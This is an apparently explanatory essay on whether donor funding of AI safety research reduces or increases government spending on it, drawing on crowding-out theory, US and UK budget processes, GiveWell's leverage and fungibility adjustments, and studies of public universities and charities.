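# Does philanthropic funding of AI safety research reduce or increase government spending on it?

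## The question, the main terms and how public research money is allocated

AI safety research is work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and on measuring their dangers. AI companies, governments and private donors all pay for it. Donors expect to give well over a billion dollars in 2026, while some of the public bodies working on the same problems have budgets of tens of millions or less. Those bodies include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests AI models and funds safety research. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which by its own account supplies a large share of the philanthropic money. People who ask how this giving affects government spending tend to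 expect it either to reduce that spending or to increase it.

One expectation is that philanthropic funding reduces government spending. Budget officials always have more good requests than money, so an official who sees large gifts going to AI safety will naturally conclude that the field has enough and that public money will do more good somewhere donors have ignored. Economists call it government free riding when a government lets donors pay for something it would otherwise have paid for.

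The other expectation is that donors help start fields that governments later fund. An agency that wants to fund a new field needs researchers to hire, methods that work and a political reason to act. Donors can pay for the early stage, when the work may not succeed, and the public programme follows once there are researchers and methods to fund.

Science funders can point to cases where private funding led to government funding. In 2011 the Kavli Foundation and two other private bodies organised a meeting on nanoscience and neuroscience. *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits that meeting as the catalyst for the BRAIN Initiative, a large research programme with federal and private partners. Cynthia Friend, Kavli's president, says more generally in Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage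 from lost federal science funding* (2026) that researchers need a proof of principle before federal agencies will consider them. Both accounts come from interested parties. Two of the four people who wrote the BRAIN article used to work at Kavli, one as its president. The article does not address whether the government would have started a brain programme anyway, so it does not establish how much credit the 2011 meeting deserves.

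### Crowding out, crowding in and the response coefficient

*Crowding out* means that one funder spends less on something because another funder spends more on it. For example, if donors add $10 million to AI safety and a government responds by cutting $4 million it had planned to spend, the field gains $6 million.

*Crowding in* means that one funder spends more on something because another funder does. For example, if donors add $10 million and a government responds with $3 million it had not planned to spend, the field gains $13 million.

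The *response coefficient* is the change in public spending on a field that one extra donated dollar causes. If a $10 million gift leads a government to cut $4 million, the coefficient is −0.4; if the government adds $3 million, it is +0.3. A coefficient of −1 is full crowding out, 0 is no effect, and anything above 0 is crowding in. With a coefficient of *r*, a gift of *D* dollars changes total spending on the field by (1 + *r*) × *D*. Total spending therefore still rises under partial crowding out. At −0.4, for example, each donated dollar adds 60 cents.

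*Additionality* is the part of a contribution that the funder would not have spent on the field anyway. If a government announces a $20 million safety programme but had already planned to spend $15 million on the same work, the additionality is $5 million.

All of these definitions are about cause and effect, which makes them hard to measure. Andreoni (2019) gives the standard warning in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* After a natural disaster, both donors and the government give more to the Red Cross, so the two sums rise together even if neither funder responds to the other. Research funding has the same problem. Federal spending on research at US universities rose from $38.0 billion in 2014 to $64.7 billion in 2024, and spending from nonprofit organisations rose from $4.0 billion to $6.7 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering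 Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). These increases, about 70% and 68% before adjusting for inflation, are compatible with a coefficient above zero, below zero or exactly zero. In AI safety, an alarming new model could similarly lead both philanthropists and the government to spend more.

### Amount, timing and content

A gift can change how much a government spends, when it spends, or what it spends on. "Crowding out" usually refers to the amount, but changes in when or on what a government spends are easy to confuse with changes in how much it spends.

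A gift can change when a government spends without changing how much it spends in the long run. If a foundation pays for an AI testing laboratory in 2026, a government that would have opened its own in 2030 might open it in 2028 instead. Public spending would be higher for two years, then the same as it would have been without the gift. An economist would therefore find crowding in when comparing budgets in 2029, but no effect when comparing them in 2035. A gift could also delay public spending if officials prefer to wait for the results of the donors' experiment.

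Whether a change in content counts as crowding out depends on how the field is defined. If an agency keeps its AI budget at $100 million but moves $5 million from safety to robotics because donors already fund safety, the effect is crowding out for safety and zero for AI as a whole. Some economists think governments should adjust their spending in this way. Murray (2012), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, argued that federal policymakers can no longer assume theirs is the only money shaping some fields, and should set their strategies accordingly. There is little evidence of such adjustment between whole disciplines. Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2023), in *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership*, found that about two-thirds of both federal and philanthropic research money at universities goes to biomedicine and health, so the two kinds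 of funder are not dividing the disciplines between them. Adjustment within disciplines could still be common, but these data are too coarse to show it.

### Which money counts

Company spending should be counted separately from donations. Companies spend much more than donors on AI research, but for their own purposes. Conn and colleagues put US business spending on basic and applied research at $127 billion in 2021, over a third more than the federal figure, and observe that most of it serves internal projects tied to the firm's strategy. An AI company's safety team may do excellent work and still leave out research that does not help the company. An official who holds back public funding because industry is spending heavily is therefore making a different judgement from one who holds it back because a foundation is. Official statistics do not fully separate the two sources. The National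 Science Foundation's *FY 2025 HERD Standard Form Questionnaire*, the official survey of university research, counts money from a company's nonprofit foundation as nonprofit money.

Research spending also needs to be counted separately from spending on policy work and training. Donors' AI safety budgets commonly combine laboratory grants with money for think tanks, advocacy and fellowships for newcomers, while government statistics mostly keep research separate. The university survey excludes outreach, most curriculum development and training grants unconnected to research projects. Federal accounts for 2024 list $43.9 billion of research and development support to universities separately from $2.1 billion of fellowships, traineeships and training grants, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *In FY 2024, Federal Science and Engineering Support for Higher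 Education Declined* (2026). Comparing a donor's whole safety portfolio with a government's research spending would therefore overstate the donor's share. The distinction also matters for cause and effect, because a grant for policy work does not directly fund research but may be the kind most likely to change government spending.

### How the United States sets its research budgets

Each federal agency pays for research that serves its own mission, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) explains. The government has no single research budget, and the national total is the sum of what the agencies spend. An AI safety programme at NIST therefore competes for money first with NIST's other programmes.

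**Guidance.** The budget process starts more than a year before the money arrives. In July 2026 the directors of the White House science office and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent agencies their priorities for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. Their memorandum, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), told agencies that, given how much the private sector invests in AI, they should favour work that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own. It also asked any agency planning a large expansion of later-stage development to justify why the work would not happen without federal support, which is in effect an additionality test. The AI instruction concerns industry, and the memorandum describes philanthropy as a partner in national missions. However, officials who ask whether companies would fund the work could easily ask the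 same about donors.

Agencies draft their budgets, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revises and approves them, and the president sends the result to Congress as a budget request. An agency that expects OMB to ask who else is funding a proposal may drop it before anyone outside the agency sees it.

**Appropriation.** Congress then passes an appropriation, the legal act by which a legislature sets how much an agency may spend. The amount can differ greatly from the request. For fiscal year 2026, the president asked for a 55% cut in research funding at the National Science Foundation. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress gave the foundation 124% more than the request, only 3% less than the year before. The request for 2027 again proposed a cut of about 55%, and Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) treats it as an opening position.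 A study that looked for crowding out in presidential requests could therefore count cuts that never took place.

Congress funds NIST through the annual appropriations act for commerce, justice and science, which divides the money among three accounts, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Legislators who want more money for a particular subject can write it into the law. They can also use a soft earmark, which is non-binding language that urges an agency to fund a named subject. People whose salaries donors pay can try to influence both, and so can opponents who would rather leave the subject to donors.

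**Division among programmes.** Once the president signs, OMB releases the funds and the agency divides them. Managers have discretion over this division because many accounts cover several programmes, and some mix research with other activities. A manager who hears that a foundation has just endowed a testing centre can put the agency's money elsewhere without changing the total that Congress voted. This kind of crowding out would be very hard to see from outside the agency. Last, the agency awards individual grants. Applicants to the National Science Foundation have to list their other funding, including private grants, so the programme officer knows who else is paying.

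The budget calendar limits how quickly a gift can affect government spending. A gift made in late 2026 would come after the 2028 budget guidance, but it could still affect the 2028 appropriation or how an agency divides money it already has.

### How the United Kingdom sets its research budgets

In Britain fewer people set research budgets, and they set them less often. The Treasury fixes each department's budget for several years in a spending review. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and investment budgets up to 2029–30. When departments bid for money, they follow the Green Book, the Treasury's appraisal manual, and compare a proposal with what would happen without it. Work that donors already pay for belongs in that baseline, so a gift can weaken a bid if the officials writing the bid know about it. Parliament approves the money each year, but members cannot add to it,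 so lobbying a friendly committee for a larger safety budget achieves much less in London than in Washington.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then divides its settlement. UK AISI is part of the department, so ministers and senior officials set its budget directly. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, receives a separate allocation and splits it among its research councils, which choose projects by peer review. Under the long-standing Haldane principle, ministers take no part in choosing individual projects. A minister who believed that donors were already funding enough AI safety research could therefore cut the institute's budget but could not block an individual safety grant from a research council.

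### How large science philanthropy is

Philanthropy paid for an estimated $27.0 billion of basic and applied research at US universities and nonprofit research organisations in 2024, or 21% of the total. The federal government paid $63.3 billion, or half of the total. These figures come from the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026). The Alliance advises science donors and has some interest in showing that they matter, but it says firmly that they cannot replace the government. The federal share of basic research funding at these institutions fell from 76% in 1965 to 51% in 2023, while the combined share of philanthropy and universities' own funds rose from 14% to 39%, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance (2025). These shares alone don't show crowding out, because the federal share can fall even when federal spending grows.

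Other published figures for the philanthropic share range from under 6% to more than 40%. Most of the variation comes from four choices about what to count.

Estimates of philanthropy's share of research funding depend on whether they include endowment income. Universities pay for a good deal of research from their own funds, which include income from past gifts. For 2023, Physics Today puts philanthropy's share at 15% without this "legacy" money and 21% with it. The legacy part is an estimate, because universities do not report where their internal funds come from. Conn and colleagues used interviews and confidential data from several universities to attribute roughly a quarter of internal research funds to endowments in 2021, and they admit to "some educated financial guesswork".

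The choice of denominator matters far more, and a writer can pick the one that suits the argument. The same team's total for 2021, $21.5 billion, equals 42% of what the federal government gave to universities and nonprofits for research, 23% of all federal spending on basic and applied research, and 8.2% of basic and applied research spending by all funders in the country, including businesses.

Estimates of philanthropic research funding also depend on which institutions and gifts are counted. In the official university survey, nonprofits funded 5.7% of university research in 2024. The survey leaves out independent research institutes, and it counts gifts that donors designate for research under "other sources" and unrestricted gifts under the university's own money. Tax records give a higher figure. Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022), in *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, traced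 about $30 billion a year in grants to institutions involved in research. However, only 30% to 40% of donations to universities were specifically for research, and the grants explicitly labelled for research or health came to nearly $4 billion.

None of these totals describes AI safety well. The nearest official category is computer and information sciences, which includes AI. In 2024, nonprofits funded $110 million of university research in that category, under 3% of the total, while the federal government funded $2.6 billion (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics). A foundation's gifts add little to public funding that large, and budget officials may well not notice them. They are much more likely to notice a donor who gives more in a year than CAISI has to spend. A response coefficient from ordinary science could therefore be too high or too low for AI safety.

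## A model of how a government responds to donors

Economists developed the theory of crowding out by asking what donors do when a government starts paying for something they support. Under strict assumptions, donors cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the government spends. A government that watches donors faces a similar choice, so much of the theory also applies to how governments respond to donations.

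### The neutrality result

Research findings are a public good, which means many people benefit from them whoever pays. Suppose a donor earns $100, gives $10 to a research field and keeps $90. Other people give the field $90, so it has $100 in all. The government then taxes the donor $1 and spends that dollar on the field. If she cuts her gift to $9, she still keeps $90 and the field still has $100. She preferred that outcome before the tax and it is still available, so she chooses it again, and the public dollar adds nothing to the field's total funding.

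Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, proved that donors cut their gifts to the poor by exactly a dollar for every dollar the government transfers, until they give nothing. More public money raises the total only after that point. Roberts (1984) reached the same dollar-for-dollar result. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, then showed that moving income from one donor to another leaves total giving unchanged, even if one cares much more about the cause, because each donor's giving changes by the same amount as their income. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) generalised the proof, and economists now call these results neutrality. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, recall that complete crowding out startled economists at the time.

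The result depends on several assumptions, which Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, set out in a review of the literature:

- Donors care about how much the field gets and are indifferent to who pays.
- A private dollar and a public dollar buy the same thing.
- Everyone who pays the tax already gives at least that much. A person who gives nothing cannot cut back.
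- Prices do not change when the money moves.

Warr's proof also covers only one public good. Later authors extended it to several, provided that some donors give to more than one and so connect the groups of givers. The result also requires donors to understand that their taxes pay for the field, which Faias and colleagues call "see-through".

When a government spends more on a cause, donors cut their giving by much less than a dollar for each extra dollar. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) suggests this may be because people give partly for the good feeling of giving, which Andreoni called a warm glow. Paying tax does not produce the same feeling, so a tax-funded dollar only partly replaces a gift, and crowding out is incomplete.

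Warm glow fits the evidence partly because Andreoni designed the theory to fit it. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, therefore ran a test that the theory could fail. They paired each participant with a child whose home had burned, and let the participant give money for the Red Cross to buy the child books. The experimenters were the only other source of money for those books, so they knew how much "others" were giving. Crowding out was 97% when others gave little and 82% when they gave a lot. The theory predicts a fall of this kind, because a donor whose cause is already well funded has little reason left to give except the glow. But in the model they fitted to the data, warm glow had less than one-twentieth of the weight of concern for the child. They do not claim that this holds for every kind of charity.

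### Letting the government respond

Heutel (2009), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, found no earlier work that modelled the government's response to donors and tested it across many kinds of charity. In Heutel's basic model, a benevolent government sets each person's tax separately. If someone gives an extra dollar to a charity, the government cuts that person's tax by a dollar and its grant to the charity by a dollar. Everyone has as much money as before, and the response coefficient, which is the change in the government's grant per extra dollar donated, is −1.

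Real treasuries do not refund gifts dollar for dollar. It is more realistic to imagine an official with a fixed budget *B*, who spends *G* on the field and the rest on everything else. Donors give the field *D*. The official chooses *G* to maximise

*a*·ln(*G* + *D*) + (1 − *a*)·ln(*B* − *G*)

The logarithms mean that each extra dollar does less good than the one before it. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the official cares about the field. At the best choice of *G*, one more dollar is worth the same in either place:

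*a*/(*G* + *D*) = (1 − *a*)/(*B* − *G*)

Solving for *G* gives

*G* = *aB* − (1 − *a*)*D*

or zero if that number is negative. Without donors, the official simply spends the share *a* of the budget on the field. Suppose *B* is $1,000 million and *a* is 0.05.

| Donors give ($m) | Government spends ($m) | Field receives ($m) | Average response coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | n/a |
| 20 | 31 | 51 | −0.95 |
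| 40 | 12 | 52 | −0.95 |
| 52.6 | 0 | 52.6 | −0.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −0.50 |

A $20 million gift adds only $1 million to the field's total funding. The coefficient is −(1 − *a*), or −0.95, rather than −1, because the gift increases the total resources available and the official spends 5% of the increase on the field. Once donations reach about $52.6 million, government spending on the field falls to zero, so further gifts displace nothing. A donor who gives after others have given $60 million therefore has no effect on public spending, even though donors as a group have displaced $50 million.

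The official in this model could be a finance minister or the manager of a single laboratory. The manager has a smaller budget but may spend a much larger share of it on the field. If the manager has $100 million to divide and *a* is 0.3, the coefficient is −0.7, and the manager stops funding the field once donors give about $43 million. The model applies only if the official knows about the gift.

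The model has so far assumed that donors give a fixed sum. If they also adjust their giving in response to government spending, the funder who wants more for the field ends up paying for all of it. Suppose donors want the field to have $100 million and will make up any shortfall. The official, who would have been content with about $50 million, can spend nothing and the field will still get $100 million. The official can only free ride in this way if confident that the donors will keep paying.

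Heutel doubts the assumption that governments are benevolent, and officials do have other motives. A minister may want the credit for opening an AI safety institute, and would not get it if a foundation opened one instead. This motive resembles warm glow and can be modeled the same way. Suppose the official puts a weight of 0.04 on the field's total funding, 0.01 on the government's own contribution and 0.95 on everything else. Without donors, the government still spends $50 million. When donors give $20 million, it spends $36.3 million, compared with $31 million if the official did not care about credit. When they give $100 million, it spends $16.1 million instead of nothing. Even this fairly small wish for credit keeps government spending above about $10 million, however much donors give.

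### A gift as information

The official may also learn something from a gift. If, after seeing the $20 million gift, the official decides that the field deserves 8% of the budget rather than 5%, the government spends $61.6 million. That is $11.6 million more than it would have spent without the gift, a coefficient of +0.58. Spending rises because the official now thinks the field needs much more money, even though the official still subtracts most of the gift from that amount.

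The gift leaves public spending unchanged if *a* rises to about 0.069. The break-even value is (*aB* + *D*)/(*B* + *D*), so a larger gift has to raise *a* by more. A $1 million gift breaks even if *a* rises from 0.05 to 0.051, while a $100 million gift breaks even only if *a* rises to 0.136. Small gifts can therefore have very large coefficients. If a $1 million study raises *a* to 0.055, the government spends about $4.1 million more, and the coefficient is above +4.

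Economists studying what one funder learns from another's contributions have mostly assumed that the government is better informed than donors. In Heutel's model, the government knows how good a charity is and donors do not. Donors take a larger public contribution as a sign that the charity is good, which makes them want to give more, but the extra money also makes them want to give less. Either effect can be larger. Heutel notes that the argument also works in reverse, with officials learning from donations, if donors are better informed and give first, and that large foundations may well know more about some charities than the government does. Heutel's estimates of how public grants respond to donations are negative but too imprecise to establish whether donations reduce or increase government funding.

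Officials have good reason to be suspicious of such signals. Andreoni points out that a charity and its informed donors both gain from making the charity look better than it is, so a donor has to give a great deal to be believed. Even a very large gift reveals little if the donor would have made it anyway. If a foundation decided years ago to support AI safety and does so every year, an official learns almost nothing new from its next grant. The official would learn more from a gift by a sceptic who had studied the field and changed their mind.

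The research a donor funds can be more persuasive than the gift itself. If a donor pays for a test and the test finds a dangerous ability in a widely used AI model, an official can examine the result without guessing at the donor's motives. The model of government represents this as a rise in *a*, just as it does a signal.

### Complements, minimum costs and habit

Adding *G* and *D* assumes that public and private research do the same job, but often they don't. Donors might pay to develop a test for dangerous AI models while the government pays to run it on classified systems. Each kind of spending would make the other more useful, so the two would be complements.

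Private donations can complement public spending without crowding it in. Suppose the official cares about the product of *G* and *D* instead of their sum, so that doubling either one doubles the result. A gift then makes public spending more productive but also reduces the field's need for more money, and with the logarithms in this model the two effects cancel exactly. The government spends the same amount whatever donors give, so the coefficient is zero. Crowding in requires stronger complementarity. If every public dollar is useless without a matching private dollar, the government spends $20 million when donors give $20 million and $40 million when they give $40 million. The coefficient is +1 until the government reaches its $50 million spending limit, and zero after that.

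A minimum viable cost can have an even larger effect. Andreoni describes fundraising for projects with large fixed costs, such as buildings. If no single donor can cover those costs, everyone may decline to give because they expect others to decline, and the project fails even though enough people want it. Fundraisers deal with this by raising about 30% of the target from a few large donors before they announce the campaign. Andreoni adds that a field experiment in a university campaign confirmed the theory.

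A government can usually afford the whole project, so its willingness to pay is more likely to be the constraint. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $60 million, produces nothing if it gets less, and is worth at most $50 million to the government. Without donors, the laboratory isn't built. A gift of $5 million changes nothing, because the government would still have to pay $55 million, more than the laboratory is worth to it. With a gift of $20 million, the government pays the remaining $40 million, and the coefficient is +2. With a gift of $60 million, it pays nothing. The most effective gift is just over $10 million, which brings in almost $50 million of public money. Each additional dollar donated reduces government spending by a dollar.

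If the laboratory costs only $45 million, the government would build it alone. The same $20 million gift then reduces government spending by $20 million, so the coefficient is −1. A donor therefore needs to know whether the government would have built the laboratory without the gift to tell whether the gift crowds public money in or out.

Officials also usually set a budget by adjusting last year's figure. Suppose the official in the main example moves spending only a fifth of the way each year towards the amount given by the formula. If donors start giving $20 million a year, public spending falls from $50 million to $46.2 million in the first year and to about $37 million by the fifth, and approaches $31 million in the long run. A researcher who compares budgets one year after the gifts begin would estimate a coefficient of −0.19, although the long-run coefficient is −0.95.

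Habit also slows increases. A gift that persuades an official to want a bigger programme may have little effect on spending for several years. But once a programme is in the budget, habit helps keep it there, so a temporary gift that starts one can still affect public spending after the donor has left.

### What the coefficient is worth to a donor

Write *b* for the response coefficient, called *r* in the earlier formula. As before, a donated dollar adds 1 + *b* dollars to the field. It also changes what the government spends on other things by −*b* dollars. If a dollar is worth *v* in the field and a displaced public dollar is worth *w* in its next use, the gift is worth

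(1 + *b*)*v* − *bw* = *v* + *b*(*v* − *w*)

With full crowding out, a donated dollar is worth *w*, because the donor has in effect paid for whatever the government does with the money it saves. If the government does not respond, the dollar is worth *v*. If the two uses are equally valuable, *b* does not affect the gift's value. If a dollar is worth 10 in the field and 1 elsewhere, the gift is worth 1.45 per dollar at *b* = −0.95 and 15.2 at *b* = +0.58.

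For AI safety, *w* could be negative. An agency that saves money on safety might spend it on making AI more powerful, which some donors would consider harmful. If such a donor puts *v* at 10 and *w* at −5, a gift with a coefficient of −0.95 is worth −4.25 per dollar, so it does harm by the donor's own standards. If the agency instead spends the savings on computer security, the gift may lose very little of its value to the donor, even with the same coefficient.

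GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on health in poor countries, routinely makes this kind of calculation. It calls crowding in "leverage" and crowding out "funging", from fungibility. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains the method with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills. The government then spends $5,000 distributing the pills, which save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have used its $5,000 to save 250 lives. GiveWell used to count everyone's costs equally, which gives $10 per life saved. It later discounted the government's costs by half, which gives $7.50. Since late 2017 it has counted only the charity's costs and subtracted the 250 lives the government would otherwise have saved, which gives about $6.67.

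The donor's formula gives the same answer. The programme saves 0.1 lives per dollar, the government's alternative saves 0.05, and *b* is +1 because each dollar of pills brings in a dollar of government spending on distribution. The gift therefore saves 0.15 lives per dollar, or 750 lives for $5,000. The example also shows that a coefficient of +1 requires demanding conditions, since the pills here are useless until someone distributes them.

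In the 2018 analysis, the adjustments for real charities ranged from multiplying cost-effectiveness by 0.8 to doubling it, compared with counting all costs equally. The lower figure was for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. The estimate doubled for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms, because governments and drug companies bore about 60% of the costs and GiveWell thought most of those resources would otherwise have done less good. Many of those resources were donated drugs, so the doubling only partly reflects how governments respond.

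GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) describes a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell estimates a 20% chance that one of the two largest global malaria funders would pay for the programme in Sokoto, Nigeria, if GiveWell did not. In Togo it puts the chance at 65%. It estimates that money the Global Fund no longer needs to spend on the programme achieves about 14% as much elsewhere. If that holds for both funders, the formula reduces the value of a gift by 17% in Sokoto and by 56% in Togo. GiveWell rates the programme at around 30 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Sokoto and around 11 times in Togo. The greater chance of displacing another funder would lower Togo's figure only to about 16 times, so other differences between the two places must account for the rest.

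GiveWell thinks there is almost no chance that the Nigerian government would step in, so most of the money displaced in Sokoto would come from other international funders. Whose money is displaced affects both *w* and *b*. GiveWell considers displaced government money about 5% as valuable as money spent on the malaria programme, compared with 14% for the Global Fund's, so a donation achieves less when it displaces a government dollar than when it displaces a Global Fund dollar.

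When a reader asked why Togo's figure was 65%, a GiveWell employee replied that these probabilities are "necessarily subjective guesses" and that GiveWell publishes ranges around them. GiveWell does have some evidence from checking what happened to bed-net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but did not fund. Other funders paid for some of them. AI safety donors could also check what happens to proposals they turn down.

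GiveWell's calculation leaves out the possibility that a donor may show that a new kind of project works and a government may take it over years later. This effect matters a great deal for AI safety. GiveWell finds it plausible but too hard to model, so it is considered separately. Partly for this reason, GiveWell gave No Lean Season, a new programme, more money in 2017 than the cost-effectiveness estimate alone would have justified.

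### A field that governments barely fund

Suppose the official with $1,000 million cares so little about a field that *a* is only 0.002. Without donors, the government spends $2 million on it. A gift of about $2 million reduces that spending to zero. A gift of $100 million displaces no more than that, so the average coefficient is −0.02. Donors to such a field can largely ignore crowding out of the current budget because the government spends so little on it. Their gifts could still displace money that the government would have started to spend later.

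An alarming AI system might then raise *a* to 0.05. Without donors, the government would now spend $50 million. If donors are already giving $100 million, the official sees twice the money the field seems to need and spends nothing. The coefficient is now −0.5, but nobody sees a cut, because public spending was almost zero before and is zero now. Someone who looked only at budgets would conclude that the government had never become interested.

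In this model, the government spends money on the field only when *a* exceeds *D*/(*B* + *D*). If donors give $100 million and the government's budget is $1 billion, the official must believe that the field deserves more than 9.1% of the combined total. The threshold is the same if donors give $1 billion and the budget is $10 billion. AI safety donors expect to give more than $1 billion in 2026, but *D* should exclude the part that pays for training and policy work.

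The prediction changes if the work donors fund does not replace what the government would fund itself. An official who wants credit for a public institute will pay for one even when donors are generous. An official may also spend money if the government needs a public laboratory to use methods that donors developed, or if donations make it possible to complete a project that was previously too expensive. In these cases, public spending should start to rise soon after officials become worried about AI. If donors instead pay for the same research that the government would have bought, public spending could stay near zero long after officials accept that the research matters.

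## Studies of private giving's effect on public budgets

The model's response coefficient can be anywhere from −1 to well above zero, depending on its assumptions, so the size of the effect must be estimated from data. There is little evidence because economists have mostly studied how donors respond when governments spend more. It consists of a few papers on American public universities, Heutel's study of charities, an undergraduate thesis on medical research, and some work on related questions such as foreign aid. The estimates range from more than full crowding out to substantial crowding in.

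### Telling cause from coincidence

Promising research can attract both private donors and government funding. Suppose a team finds a promising way to detect deception in AI models, and donors respond with $10 million and a government agency with $20 million. If the agency would have spent $25 million without the donations, each donated dollar reduced its spending by 50 cents, a response coefficient of −0.5. Someone who sees only that both budgets rose by these amounts may conclude that each donated dollar brought in two dollars of public money. Andreoni's Red Cross example illustrates the same error with a disaster instead of a discovery.

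The opposite error is just as easy to make. For example, a state might cut its university's budget by $10 million to close a deficit, and alumni might give an extra $4 million to help. The university might also respond by hiring more fundraisers. Gifts would then rise as public money fell, which would look like crowding out even though the gifts did not cause the cut.

It is unclear how often donors step in when public funding is cut. Desjacques (2026), a research note, advises nonprofit managers that private donations are unlikely to replace lost public funding. If that is right, rescue gifts distort the estimates less than one might fear. But even partial replacement can distort them. In the example above, donors replaced only 40% of the lost funding, and a naive comparison would still show public funding falling by $2.50 for each donated dollar.

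Researchers can remove some of these distortions by comparing each university or charity with itself over time, which takes out permanent differences such as a famous name or rich alumni. They can also control for measurable factors, such as the state of the economy. Neither method removes the distortion that arises when a new discovery or an ambitious new university president attracts both gifts and public money in the same year.

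The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much donors give but has no other connection to government spending. For example, a jump in shipping shares might enrich a foundation whose founder made a fortune in shipping, so that the fields it supports receive $10 million more in gifts than similar fields. If the government then spends $3 million less on the supported fields than on the similar ones, the estimated response coefficient is −3/10, or −0.3. The difference in public spending probably reflects the gifts, because the shipping boom did not make the research any better and had nothing to do with the government's budget.

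An instrument can fail because it barely changes donations, a problem economists call a weak instrument. If the shipping boom had raised donations by only $0.5 million, the researcher would be dividing by a small number, and a chance difference of $1 million in public spending would produce a coefficient of +2 or −2. An instrument can also fail because it affects public spending other than through donations. The share prices of AI companies would be a bad instrument for AI safety donations because a boom in AI makes some donors richer and also makes officials pay more attention to AI.

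The correction can reverse a result. *Charitable Giving Responses to Education Budgets* (Meer and Tajali, 2021) examines gifts to American schoolteachers through the website DonorsChoose. Gifts and school budgets rose together in the raw data. With an instrument for the budgets, larger budgets reduced giving, but by small amounts relative to the budgets. The study measures how donors respond to governments, but the correction also reversed the result in the best study of how governments respond to outside research money, described below.

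### State support for public universities

American public universities receive money from their state government and from donors, and their accounts record both amounts, which makes them well suited to studying government free riding. In *Does the Government Free Ride?*, Becker and Lindsay (1994) examined whether states give less to public universities that attract more gifts. Economists usually cite the paper for the finding that states cut funding by about a dollar for each dollar donated, as the neutrality theorem predicts.

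The later estimates are smaller but still large. Sav (2012), in *Government Free Riding in the Public Provision of Higher Education*, used data on more than 1,000 public colleges and universities and found that each donated dollar reduced their state funding by 83 cents. At universities that grant research doctorates, the reduction was 71 cents, so a $10 million gift would leave such a university only $2.9 million better off. Sav compares these results with figures of 45 cents for the 1960s and $1.07 for the 1980s, the latter probably from Becker and Lindsay.

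Sav asked the same question two years earlier in *Private Giving Crowding Government Funding in Public Higher Education* (2010), using an instrumental variable. The two studies' estimates, shown in the table as response coefficients, are very different.

| Type of institution | 2010 estimate | 2012 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All public institutions | −0.43 | −0.83 |
| Doctoral universities | −0.43 | −0.71 |
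| Master's-level colleges | +0.32 to +0.92 | −0.87 |
| Two-year colleges | +0.32 to +0.92 | −1.10 |

The estimate for two-year colleges changed sign between the two papers, a difference of at least $1.42 per donated dollar. States did not change their behaviour that much between the papers, so the difference must come mostly from the data and the statistical method. Doctoral universities are the only group for which both papers found crowding out, and even there the estimate rose by about two-thirds.

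The largest estimates are also hard to believe. If a college loses $1.10 of state money for each dollar it receives in gifts, every gift makes it poorer, yet colleges keep fundraising. They may not know how legislators will respond, but it is at least as likely that some of the estimated effect is the rescue giving described above. Sav found that state funding was significantly lower in 2003–04 and 2006–07 than in 2000–01, so universities had good reason to seek private money in those years. The crowding out remained after Sav adjusted for the business cycle and for changes in states' spending priorities, but those adjustments would not catch a cut to one university that led its alumni to give more.

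These numbers are also hard to apply to a whole field because they show only what happens to the university that receives the gift. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a well-endowed flagship campus, and the legislature responds by moving $8 million of the campus's state funding to a poorer college. The response coefficient is −0.8 for the flagship but zero for higher education as a whole, because total state spending has not changed. A donor who wants to support a field of research, and is happy for anyone competent to do it, needs the coefficient for total spending on that field, which the university studies do not provide.

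### Charities with government grants

Heutel's study covers far more kinds of organisation, using tax returns from 1998 to 2003 for almost 30,000 American social service charities in areas such as housing, food and employment. It uses membership dues as the instrument for donations. Charities with more members tend to receive more in both dues and donations, but dues mainly pay for members' own benefits, such as magazines and cheaper tickets. An official deciding on a food bank's grant should therefore have no reason to consider how much it collects in dues.

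The imprecise negative estimates described earlier come from the 2009 working paper. In the published version, Heutel finds no evidence that donations affect government grants, and the estimates are very unstable. Four of Heutel's six versions of the test gave negative coefficients, which imply that a charity loses between 30 cents and $1.70 of government grants per donated dollar, but only one of the four was statistically significant. The coefficient became positive and significant when Heutel left out the observations with the largest donations or grants. It was also large and positive when Heutel allowed for changes in charities' fundraising spending.

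Most of this instability probably comes from the instrument. Dues predict donations poorly, and in most of the six versions they fell below the usual threshold for a strong instrument. Dues may also be related to government funding for reasons other than donations. A fast-growing charity could gain members, donors and government contracts at the same time, and this growth would look like crowding in. Heutel acknowledges these problems and advises caution about the results. The study therefore cannot rule out either heavy crowding out or crowding in.

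The tax data Heutel used combine gifts from foundations and individual donors. Heutel suggests testing the two separately, since officials may learn more from foundations' grants. That would be a much better test for AI safety, where large foundations play a major role.

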